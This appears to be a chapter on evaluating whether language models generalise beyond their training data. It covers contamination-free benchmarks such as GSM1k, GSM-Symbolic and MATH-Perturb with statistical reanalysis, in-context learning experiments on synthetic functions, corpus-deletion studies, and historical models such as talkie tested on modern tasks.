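| Familiar task under a changed rule | The right answer to a familiar question | Whether the model understood the rule, and how hard it is to apply |
| Task with invented words, languages or games | The words or rules | Whether the model knows this kind of puzzle |

### Problems published after the training cutoff

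Evaluators can test a model on problems written after its training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data. *MathArena* (2025) takes its problems from mathematics competitions, which produce new and difficult ones every year. It tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page lists 1,734 items, some of which ask for a written proof that judges grade criterion by criterion. LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming and records when each problem appeared, so an evaluator can compare a model's accuracy on problems from before and after the model's cutoff.

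Test items have to be written after the model's last training stage ends, including any reinforcement learning, and developers don't always give that date. The evaluator also has to switch off web search. A problem from February 2025 is new to a model trained in 2024, but a model trained in 2026 may have seen it along with published solutions. A new problem can also be an older one in different words.

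High scores on new problems are easier to interpret than low ones, because a model can't solve most of a new competition by reciting answers. A lower score on this year's problems than on last year's might only mean that this year's are harder. Epoch AI addresses this by placing competition problems on a single difficulty scale that combines two existing sets of ratings. Using MathArena's data, it found that publicly available models solved over 95% of problems rated 5 or below, and that GPT-5 solved over 67% of those rated 6 to 7. An evaluator can compare a model's scores on old and new problems with the same rating, provided that problems that are hard for people are also hard for models.

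### New problems matched to an old test

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a test that, unlike a competition, was designed to repeat an earlier one. They suspected that models had trained on the earlier test, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems public since 2021. People looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, which reduced the set from 2,108 problems to 1,419. A quality audit left 1,375. The researchers dropped another 170 to match the size of the answers to GSM8K's, leaving 1,205.

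They checked in three ways that the two tests were equally hard:

- Nineteen people saw sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models with training data from before GSM8K, scored about the same on both tests.

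The second check is rather coarse. If we treat the two rounds as independent, the difference of 0.29 problems has a margin of error of nearly 0.8, so GSM1k could still be about a tenth harder. The third check is similarly coarse, since models that are bad at mathematics would solve few problems on either test.

Scores fell by up to 8 points from GSM8K to GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k at almost every model size. The strongest models of 2024 scored about the same on both tests, and several Claude models scored slightly higher on GSM1k. This supports the claim that GSM1k isn't harder, although scores close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show.

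A drop doesn't mean that the model only memorised. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems. A drop can also have causes other than leaked test items. Zhang, Da and colleagues compared each model's drop with the probability it gave to the text of GSM8K, and found a rank correlation of only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed hardly any drop. Math-Shepherd dropped a lot, although it gave the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. The researchers suggest that developers can fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by collecting similar training data or by releasing whichever checkpoint scores best on it.

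They also committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025. Once a test is public, models trained afterwards may have seen it.

### Interpreting a drop of 8 points

Suppose a model gets 82% on 1,000 old items and 74% on 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0184

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 3.6 points either way, so the drop is probably between 4.4 and 11.6 points. Luck in the choice of items is therefore unlikely to explain it. But a difference in difficulty could produce the same scores as memorisation, so the interval can't be used to identify the cause.

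| | Old test | New test, if it has more hard items | New test, if memorisation had raised the old score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of easy items | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy on easy items | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Accuracy on hard items | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 74% | 74% |

In the third column, the model is as good at each kind of item as before, so the whole drop comes from the mix. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator can sort the items by difficulty before the test, for example by how many people solve them, and compare old and new items within each group. A drop that remains within the groups can't come from the mix, though the sorting may have missed some other source of difficulty.

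If each new item is a variant of an old one, the evaluator can also compare them in pairs. Suppose the model solves 130 items only in their old form and 50 only in their new form. The drop is still 8 points, but the interval shrinks to about 2.6 points either way, because items with the same result in both forms no longer add noise.

### Old problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used variants of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which names and numbers can vary, and generated 50 versions of each, for a total of 5,000 problems. They tested 25 models with eight worked examples in the prompt. In other versions, they added either two clauses that lengthen the problem or one clause irrelevant to the answer.

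| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The paper attracted a lot of attention and several replies.

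The versions with two added clauses provide the least evidence about memorisation. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost to $24. The second gives a 25% discount on bills above $10, which reduces it to $18. *LPDS* (2026), which builds on the same templates, describes these additions as irrelevant, but they change the answer and require more steps. We would expect any solver that sometimes makes mistakes to score lower on them.

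The disagreement about new names and numbers is partly statistical. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, point out that there are only 100 original problems. In the example above, a score of 82% on 100 items would by itself have a margin of error of about 7.5 points. Testing each model separately, they found that three did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under these assumptions, but their own test treats the score on the original 100 as exact.

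Neither approach seems quite right, because the first doesn't account for the templates that old and new problems share, and the second doesn't account for each original being only one of many possible versions. A compromise is to treat the originals as one more set of 100 drawn from the same templates. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% over the 50 new sets, with a standard deviation of 2.99 points. Its 87% on the originals is 2.6 standard deviations above that average, which would be unusual by chance. Phi-3.5-mini's score on the originals is 1.7 standard deviations above its average, which is less convincing.

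Two of the four significant results may also reflect a mistake in the published table. The base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have exactly the same averages and standard deviations on the new problems as their instruction-tuned versions, although the base and tuned scores on the original problems differ by 17 and 13 points. It looks as if someone copied these figures from one row to the other.

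Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the answers with a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 showed a significant change. They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range didn't increase significantly. After they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. When the models wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, larger numbers no longer lowered their scores significantly.

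Ivanova and colleagues estimated how large this effect could be for one template. The original problem involves 62 toys, but the template only allows totals between 100 and 500. They measured Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on additions of various lengths and calculated that it would do all three sums correctly 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference would come from errors in addition, not reasoning. The model's actual drop on the whole test was 5.9 points, but this template may not be typical.

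I would not conclude from these replies that the effect was imaginary.

A moderate drop can fail to reach statistical significance, especially with only 100 templates. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. But the models they tested all have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

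### Irrelevant clauses and misread instructions

The drops in the last column of the table are far too large to be due to chance, and Ivanova and colleagues agree that they are significant for every model. The dispute here is about what the models did wrong. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

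The models may have applied a familiar pattern in which such a clause calls for a subtraction. They may also have treated the mention of the small kiwis as a sign that they mattered. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests the second explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released the original problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, meant to be irrelevant, for 945 problems. Across all 945, the drops in accuracy were close to the original ones. GPT-5.5 then filtered the set down to the 117 problems whose clauses it classified as truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which isn't distinguishable from zero.

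This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop, but the check may have been too strict. For example, it rejected the clause "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which most people would ignore when asked about today's price. On a similar problem in the original test, o1-preview applied last year's lower prices to a purchase made now. A language model that rejects clauses like this may therefore be removing the items that confuse language models. This is less of a worry because a second model that did the same check kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. With 117 problems, though, an accuracy near 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so there could still be a small effect.

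Demonstrations can also test whether a model misread the instruction. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight worked problems whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause, which should have made the intended reading clear. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Ambiguity therefore probably doesn't fully explain these two small models' errors, unless they also failed to learn from the demonstrations.

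### Old problems that need a new method

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method of solution unchanged, so a model that has memorised the method can still succeed. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American competition problems. The simple version can be solved in the same way as the original. The hard version changes the original just as little, but in a way that makes the old method fail.

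In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten around a table, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 groups of three, of which 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a certain order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. Only two of the six orders put the middle person second, so the answer is 1/36. In repeated trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes came from treating the problem as the original one.

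All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. For example, o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. Since the hard versions require more advanced mathematics, this drop alone doesn't show that the model relied on memory. Three comparisons help separate the causes.

The first uses the fact that MATH has a public training set as well as a test set. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the originals from the training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. On the simple versions, it scored 7.3% for the training set and 7.8% for the test set. A difference that disappears when the numbers in the problems change is strong evidence of memorisation. o1-mini scored 93.9% and 94.8% on the originals, and 93.3% and 97.4% on the simple versions, so there is no sign that it had memorised the training problems.

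Huang and colleagues also read 20 of each model's wrong answers to hard versions. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. These percentages are rough because they represent only eight and five errors.

Finally, they put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a demonstration. For the large models, this corrected 24% to 40% of the earlier errors, but it also introduced new errors equal to 18% to 40% of the earlier number. The hard problem was the same with and without the demonstration, so its difficulty can't explain the new errors. Some may be due to chance, since these models don't always give the same answer twice, but the rest suggest that a familiar solution can mislead a model.

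Current models have largely solved the original problems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard, which uses a selection of problems from MATH, with 96.4% in January 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. A score on the originals can't show whether the same models would do well on the hard versions.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

An evaluator can also keep the question the same and change the rule that determines the answer. The best-known example, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023), tested models on eleven familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules. One was addition in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10. The sum 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9. A model that has only memorised sums will answer 81, while one that has learned how carrying works can adapt the method to base 9.

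Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the other models they tested could often do the changed tasks to some extent, but consistently did worse than on the normal ones. To check whether the models understood the new rule, they also asked simple questions, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). If a model gets these right but the sums wrong, it probably didn't misread the instruction.

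The comprehension questions don't show whether the changed task is harder in itself. People who understand base 9 would also make more mistakes in it than in base 10. A better comparison uses two rules that are equally complicated but not equally common, like the ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression*, where GPT-4 did far better with rot-13 than with a shift of two. The scores from 2023, like the cipher results, shouldn't be applied to current models.

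### Invented words and what they guarantee

Psychologists have long used invented words, called nonce words, to separate knowledge of a rule from memory of examples. In 1958, Jean Berko showed children a picture of an imaginary creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two and asked them to complete "There are two ...". A child who says "wugs" can't be repeating a plural they have heard before, so they must be applying a rule or drawing an analogy with words like "bugs".

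Testing a child with an invented word depends on knowing that the child has never heard it. Hupkes and colleagues note that researchers could run such tests on large language models, but that without the training data it is hard to tell whether a word is new to the model. A short, pronounceable word may well occur somewhere on the web as a username, a brand or a spelling mistake. "Wug" is now a bad choice because so many textbooks give its plural. The tokenizer also splits even a completely new word into familiar tokens.

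Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use them in sentences. Hupkes and colleagues describe this as a qualitative study, so it shows that the model could do the task but not how reliably.

Researchers can also use human experiments to check difficulty. If the invented version is as easy as the familiar one for people but harder for a model, the extra difficulty is specific to the model. GSM1k's timed test with people served the same purpose. A fair comparison requires instructions that are equally clear to both, and it would also give the model some demonstrations, because people usually get a few practice items.

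An evaluator can get a stronger guarantee that the model hasn't seen a test item by making the pairing of words and meanings new, instead of relying on the words alone to be new. Twenty invented words can be matched with 20 meanings in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and even a corpus of ten trillion tokens could contain only a tiny fraction of them. If the evaluator draws one matching at random and puts it in the prompt, the model almost certainly hasn't seen it before. This method doesn't require access to the training data, and it works equally well for the rules of an invented game.

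The model may have seen this kind of puzzle before, since books and websites contain many codes to crack and sentences to translate from made-up languages. To find out how much the invented vocabulary matters, the evaluator can set the same puzzles with real words from a well-known language, keeping the grammar and the number of steps the same, and compare the two scores.

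## Controlling the training data instead of the test items

Researchers who train a model themselves can rule out that it trained on similar puzzles, which even a test with invented words can't do. They leave a class of tasks, a grammatical construction or all text after a certain date out of the training data, then test the model on what they left out. Because training is expensive, these models are far smaller than the ones most people use, and some don't process language.

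### Learning a function from the prompt

The simplest experiments replace text with numbers. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with 9.5 million parameters. Each training sequence looked like a few-shot prompt:

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, x_query

Every input x was a list of 20 random numbers. The function f multiplied each number by its own hidden coefficient and added up the results. The 20 coefficients together are called w. With two numbers per input and coefficients of 2 and −1, the input (3, 1) would give 5 and (0, 4) would give −4. Anyone who worked out the coefficients from these examples could then answer 1 for (1, 1). Each sequence had a new w, which was its task, and the transformer had to infer it from the demonstrations.

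Twenty demonstrations determine 20 coefficients, so least squares, the standard method for fitting such functions, makes no error after that. Garg and colleagues measured error on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Their transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. Memorised tasks can't explain this accuracy, because even the best of the roughly 32 million lists of coefficients used in training would have given an error of about 0.2. A version trained on only 10,000 lists was about as accurate, although its best list would have given an error of about 0.5.

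They then tested the model under shifts between the training prompts and the test prompts, for example in the size of the inputs, and under shifts between the demonstrations and the query within a prompt. In one test of the second kind, each of the 20 numbers kept the same sign in all the demonstrations, while the query almost always had a different combination of signs.

| Change at test time | Error after 40 demonstrations |
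|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs vary in only 10 of the 20 dimensions | 0.0006 |
| Query has different signs from the demonstrations | 0.004 |
| Coefficients three times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs twice as large | 0.043 |
| Inputs a third as large | 0.30 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

Garg and colleagues call the model quite robust, which is fair for most of these rows. But least squares would have no error in any of them, so the transformer had learned an approximation that fails when the inputs are much larger or smaller than in training. The robustness to larger coefficients is also a modest result, because the normal distribution that generated the training coefficients could produce such tasks, though very rarely.

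Later studies excluded whole tasks from training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues limited the number of linear functions a transformer trained on, and argued that it needs a sufficiently diverse set to learn new ones from a prompt. The best possible predictor for a fixed list of training tasks would treat every prompt as coming from that list. A transformer that solves new tasks departs from this ideal, hence the term "non-Bayesian" in the title.

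### Outside and between the training classes

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained the same kind of transformer on mixtures of different classes of function. In one mixture, half the training sequences came from dense linear functions, with 20 non-zero coefficients, and half from sparse ones, with two. The resulting model performed about as well on each class as a model trained on that class alone. It apparently used the demonstrations to identify the class of each sequence, much as the latent-task account would predict.

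The specialist models did poorly on each other's functions, even though both classes are linear. The dense specialist's failure on sparse functions is unsurprising, because 16 demonstrations can't determine 20 unknown coefficients unless most are assumed to be zero, and training on dense functions doesn't teach that assumption. The sparse specialist's failure on dense functions is better evidence that training on a narrow class produces a narrow method.

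Yadlowsky and colleagues then tested functions between two classes. They trained a model on straight lines and sine waves, then gave it demonstrations from a weighted sum of the two, such as half a line plus half a wave. Each training sequence had used either a line or a wave, never a sum. The model could choose between the two classes, and its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated the sum. When both parts contributed substantially, the predictions became erratic and didn't follow the demonstrations.

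In their last test, Yadlowsky and colleagues used only one class of functions, sine waves. They trained the model on waves with an average frequency of 1, drawn so that frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 were extremely rare. The model still did well on test waves that were somewhat uncommon in training, but much worse on rarer ones. They conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any general ability to extrapolate.

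### How much of the task space training must cover

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how much coverage is enough, using linear functions of ten numbers. They required the squares of the ten coefficients to add up to 1, which makes each task a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The angle between two points shows how similar the tasks are, and tasks on opposite sides of the sphere give opposite answers to every input.

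The experiment has three steps:

1. Pick one point as the pole, and draw training tasks only from the cap of the sphere within an angle φ of it. A φ of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it.
2. Train a separate transformer for each φ from 15° to 180°, in steps of 15°, with a new task for every sequence.
3. Test each transformer on new tasks from bands 5° wide, at increasing distances from the pole. For a model trained on a 60° cap, a band at 30° is inside the training distribution and a band at 100° is outside it.

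Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside their cap and worse beyond it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the pole. Goddard and colleagues call the first solution specialised and the second general-purpose. But models trained on caps of 45° or more already had some success outside them.

When they added random noise with a variance of 0.25 to the outputs, the switch moved to about 135°. A classification version of the task also switched near 135°, and a nonlinear version near 60° or 135°, depending on how they drew its parameters. Transformers with two, three and ten layers all switched at about 120°.

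An angle of 120° sounds like two thirds of the sphere, but it covers much more. In ten dimensions, most of the surface lies near the equator. The geometry gives these figures:

| Half-angle of the training cap | Share of the ten-dimensional sphere | Share of an ordinary sphere | Error at 175° from using the nearest training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 15% | 3.29 |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 1.83 |
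| 120° | 94% | 75% | 0.85 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 85% | 0.47 |

At the switch, the training region therefore contained 94% of all possible tasks. That makes the result less dramatic, though the tasks outside the region were still up to 60° from the nearest training task. Coverage alone doesn't determine when the switch happens. When Goddard and colleagues repeated the experiment with three coefficients, the switch still came near 120°, where the cap covers only three quarters of the sphere.

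### Why the ideal predictor can't leave the cap

The transformers that generalised did better on tasks outside the cap than the best possible predictor for their training data. That predictor averages over tasks, weighting them by Bayes' rule as in the latent-task account. Tasks outside the cap have a prior probability of zero, so they never get weight. Goddard and colleagues conclude that the best this predictor can do is converge on the training task nearest to the right one.

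With a 120° cap and a test task at 175°, the nearest training task is 55° away. Using it gives an average squared error of 2 − 2 cos 55°, or about 0.85. An average of several points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so the ideal predictor could do somewhat better, but no average of tasks in the cap would get the error below about 0.25. The general-purpose transformers did get below it, which was possible only because they had not become ideal Bayesian predictors. In their theory, Tong and colleagues count the gap between a real model and the ideal one as an error, but here that gap leads to the right answer.

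A comparison with least squares suggests why the switch happens. When the prompt had few demonstrations, models trained on narrow caps beat least squares on tasks inside the cap, because they had learned which tasks were likely. With a wide cap, that knowledge helps little, and the transformers behaved much like least squares. Specialising therefore improves performance in training only when the tasks are similar. A model can also beat a general solver on familiar tasks with few demonstrations and still fail on unfamiliar ones.

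### Three phases

In the experiments so far, the models saw a new task in every sequence. To combine their measure with the one used by Raventós and colleagues, Goddard and colleagues varied both the width of the cap and the number of different training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. They trained 480 models and sorted the results into three phases, counting an error as low if it was under 1% of the maximum:

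- In-weights learning: with few training tasks, the model fits those tasks but fails on new ones, both inside and outside the cap.
- Generalisation within the task distribution: with many tasks from a narrow cap, the model solves new tasks inside the cap only.
- Generalisation outside the task distribution: with many tasks from a wide cap, it solves new tasks everywhere.

The cap's width and the number of tasks interact, so a wide cap doesn't help if its tasks are too sparse. An evaluator who tests only inside the cap can't tell the second phase from the third, because models in both phases score well there.

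The general-purpose solution also has limits. The experiment changed which tasks occurred but kept the distribution of inputs the same. Goddard and colleagues discuss a study by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz in which transformers failed when the inputs shifted instead, and suggest that the study's training inputs were too uniform. They also discuss a study by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. Such tasks can't be produced by adding and subtracting training tasks, which helps explain the failure. By contrast, any cap, however narrow, contains ten tasks that can be combined in this way to produce every other task on the sphere.

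### Deleting a construction from a corpus

Researchers have no agreed way to measure the angle between two tasks for text, but they can delete something specific from a corpus, train a new model on the rest and test it on what they deleted. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that applies this method to many grammatical phenomena, describes the method's purpose as causal. Searching the corpus can show that the training data contained a construction, while retraining without those sentences shows whether the model needed them to learn the construction.

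*Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) controls the training data to study sentences such as "She can't boil an egg, let alone cook a banquet." The construction is rare and has unusual rules. It normally needs a negative, so "She can boil an egg, let alone cook a banquet" sounds wrong. It also implies a scale, so cooking a banquet has to be harder than boiling an egg.

The researchers used BabyLM, a corpus roughly matched to the amount of language a person encounters while growing up. A program removed every sentence containing the construction. They repeated the training with five different filters. Some also removed relatives of the construction, such as "not to mention", which the model might have learned from instead. One removed every sentence with the word "let", and another removed every sentence with either "let" or "alone", about 180,000 sentences in total.

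The test used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which follows the rule. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher score:

score = (log probability of the sentence − log probability of its words taken separately) ÷ length

Subtracting the second term keeps a sentence from scoring lower just because it contains a rare word. The researchers recalculated this term for each filtered corpus because deleting sentences changes how common the words are.

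The models generalised to the form of the construction but not to its meaning. Even with the construction left in the corpus, the model got only 4.9% of the pairs about the scale right, where guessing would give 50%, so it consistently preferred the wrong sentence. The filters that remove "let" and "alone" everywhere also check the test itself. If a model can pass when the construction consists of words it has never seen, it must be getting the answer from something else in the sentence.

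*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) applied the same approach to phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which a singular article goes with a plural noun. Models can learn such phrases from more common related ones, such as "a few days", so deleting the construction by search pattern leaves many of the patterns that make it predictable. The deletion still creates a distribution shift, which researchers can make larger by deleting the related phrases too.

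### Testing a model from 1930 on Python

A cutoff date removes much more from the training data than filtering out a construction does. Ordinary tests written after a model's cutoff contain new problems of a familiar kind, but an early enough cutoff removes the whole kind from training. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose this cutoff because earlier works are in the public domain in the United States.

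Digital computers didn't exist in 1930, so talkie should never have seen a computer program. Levine and colleagues tested whether it could write one in Python. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions into the prompt as demonstrations, followed by a problem from HumanEval. HumanEval has 164 problems, which Synthesis AI compares to easy questions in an interview for a programming job. Each problem gives the name and description of a function, and the model has to write the code, which counts as correct if it passes all the problem's tests.

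The reported measure was pass@100, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. In general, if the evaluator generates n programs for a problem and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. The evaluator averages the result over all problems.

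A large k makes the measure lenient. If 2 of 200 programs are correct, pass@1 is 1%, but pass@100 is about 75%. OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code*, which introduced HumanEval in 2021, reports that its Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample for each and 70.2% with 100. This leniency is useful for testing whether a model like talkie can write a correct program at all. A potential user learns little from the score, since someone still has to find the correct program among the wrong ones.

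Levine and colleagues ran the test on models of increasing size trained on old text, each paired with a model trained on web text, which includes code. The models trained on old text did far worse than the models trained on web text but improved slowly with scale. Every correct program from the old-text models was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

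The most interesting one reverses a cipher. The prompt included a function that shifts each letter five places forward, and talkie had to write the function that shifts it back. It copied the first function and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but 100 attempts are also likely to produce a copy of the program with one character changed. One could test this by counting the attempts that made a different small change, or by using functions whose inverse takes more than a change of sign.

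### What the web-trained twin controls for

talkie's own partner is a 13-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers' list of models, gives it the same architecture and amount of training compute as talkie, so differences in their scores should come from the training text. talkie did worse on average in standard tests. On questions of knowledge, leaving out those that would make no sense in 1930 cut the gap roughly in half. On language understanding and numeracy, the two were similar.

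The twins' training texts differ in quality as well as date. All of talkie's corpus comes from scanned pages, and the software that turns scans into text makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The gap between the twins therefore reflects both the missing modern text and the errors in the old text. A third model, trained on web pages with similar errors added, would help to separate the two effects.

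One experiment shows how quickly further training can shrink a difference between the twins. A developer fine-tuned both on recorded attempts to fix software, using 100,000 of them for talkie, and tested them on 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python projects. *talkie-1930-coder* solved 4.5% on average, and the web-trained version, which ricdomolm describes in *talkie-web-coder*, solved 5.8%. One model had five test runs and the other had three, so the difference could be chance. Both scores are so low that a real difference in ability might not show. Still, the lack of earlier exposure to computers seems to have made little difference after this much training on the task, whereas it made a large difference when the models were given only a prompt.

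### Later facts in an old corpus

Levine and colleagues describe models like talkie as free of contamination "by construction", but this depends on the dates in the corpus being right. When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. Levine and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They had filtered the corpus with a program that searches for anachronistic phrases, but such a filter can miss modern documents with wrong dates and old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

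How much this matters depends on the test. A preface that mentions Roosevelt ruins a test of forecasting but not a test of Python. A mislabelled computing manual would be a bigger problem for the Python test, but searching the corpus for common Python expressions could find it.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to limit leakage further. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. To check for leakage, they asked several historical models about 1,744 events from before and after their cutoffs. These are the results when an answer only had to show real knowledge of the event, without the right year:

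| Model, after instruction tuning | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The leakage rates in the last column are hard to interpret without the column before it. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leakage, but it could hardly answer anything about its own period either. TypewriterLM has a lower leakage rate than talkie but recalls far fewer earlier events, so these figures don't show that its corpus is cleaner.

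Luo and colleagues traced two leaked facts, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a problem in the library records. For journals and other series, the recorded date can be the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s can therefore pass a 1913 filter if its series began early enough.

As a second check, Levine and colleagues measured how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under talkie. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for several historical models but not for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on modern text. These results support the cutoffs in general, but a few leaked events may not show up in an average over many.

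### Old and modern wording

A historical model may fail a modern test because of the test's wording as well as its subject. Luo and colleagues separated these two causes using HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. They first removed items that depend on modern knowledge, leaving timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite these items in an older style, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

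| Model | Original | Modern subjects removed | Rewritten in older style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Removing modern subjects hardly changed the scores. Rewriting the items in old prose lowered the scores of both modern models and raised those of TypewriterLM and GPT-1900, while talkie's small rise wasn't significant. If the rewritten items had only been harder, all the scores should have fallen. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, they are much better evidence of a shift in wording than a drop in one model's score would be. The size of the effect is less certain, because a modern model's imitation of old prose may differ from prose written at the time.

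On *Chronologic*, a benchmark based on real texts from 1831 to 1930, the web-trained twin, rather than talkie, is the model further from its training data. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that each model gave to right and wrong answers. talkie chose the right missing passage in 39.5% of cases and its twin in 18.2%. On questions of knowledge and inference from the period, talkie scored 44.0% and the twin 34.1%. An evaluator can measure the shift better by running both models on both old and modern tests than by using either test alone, because a difference in general ability affects both tests.

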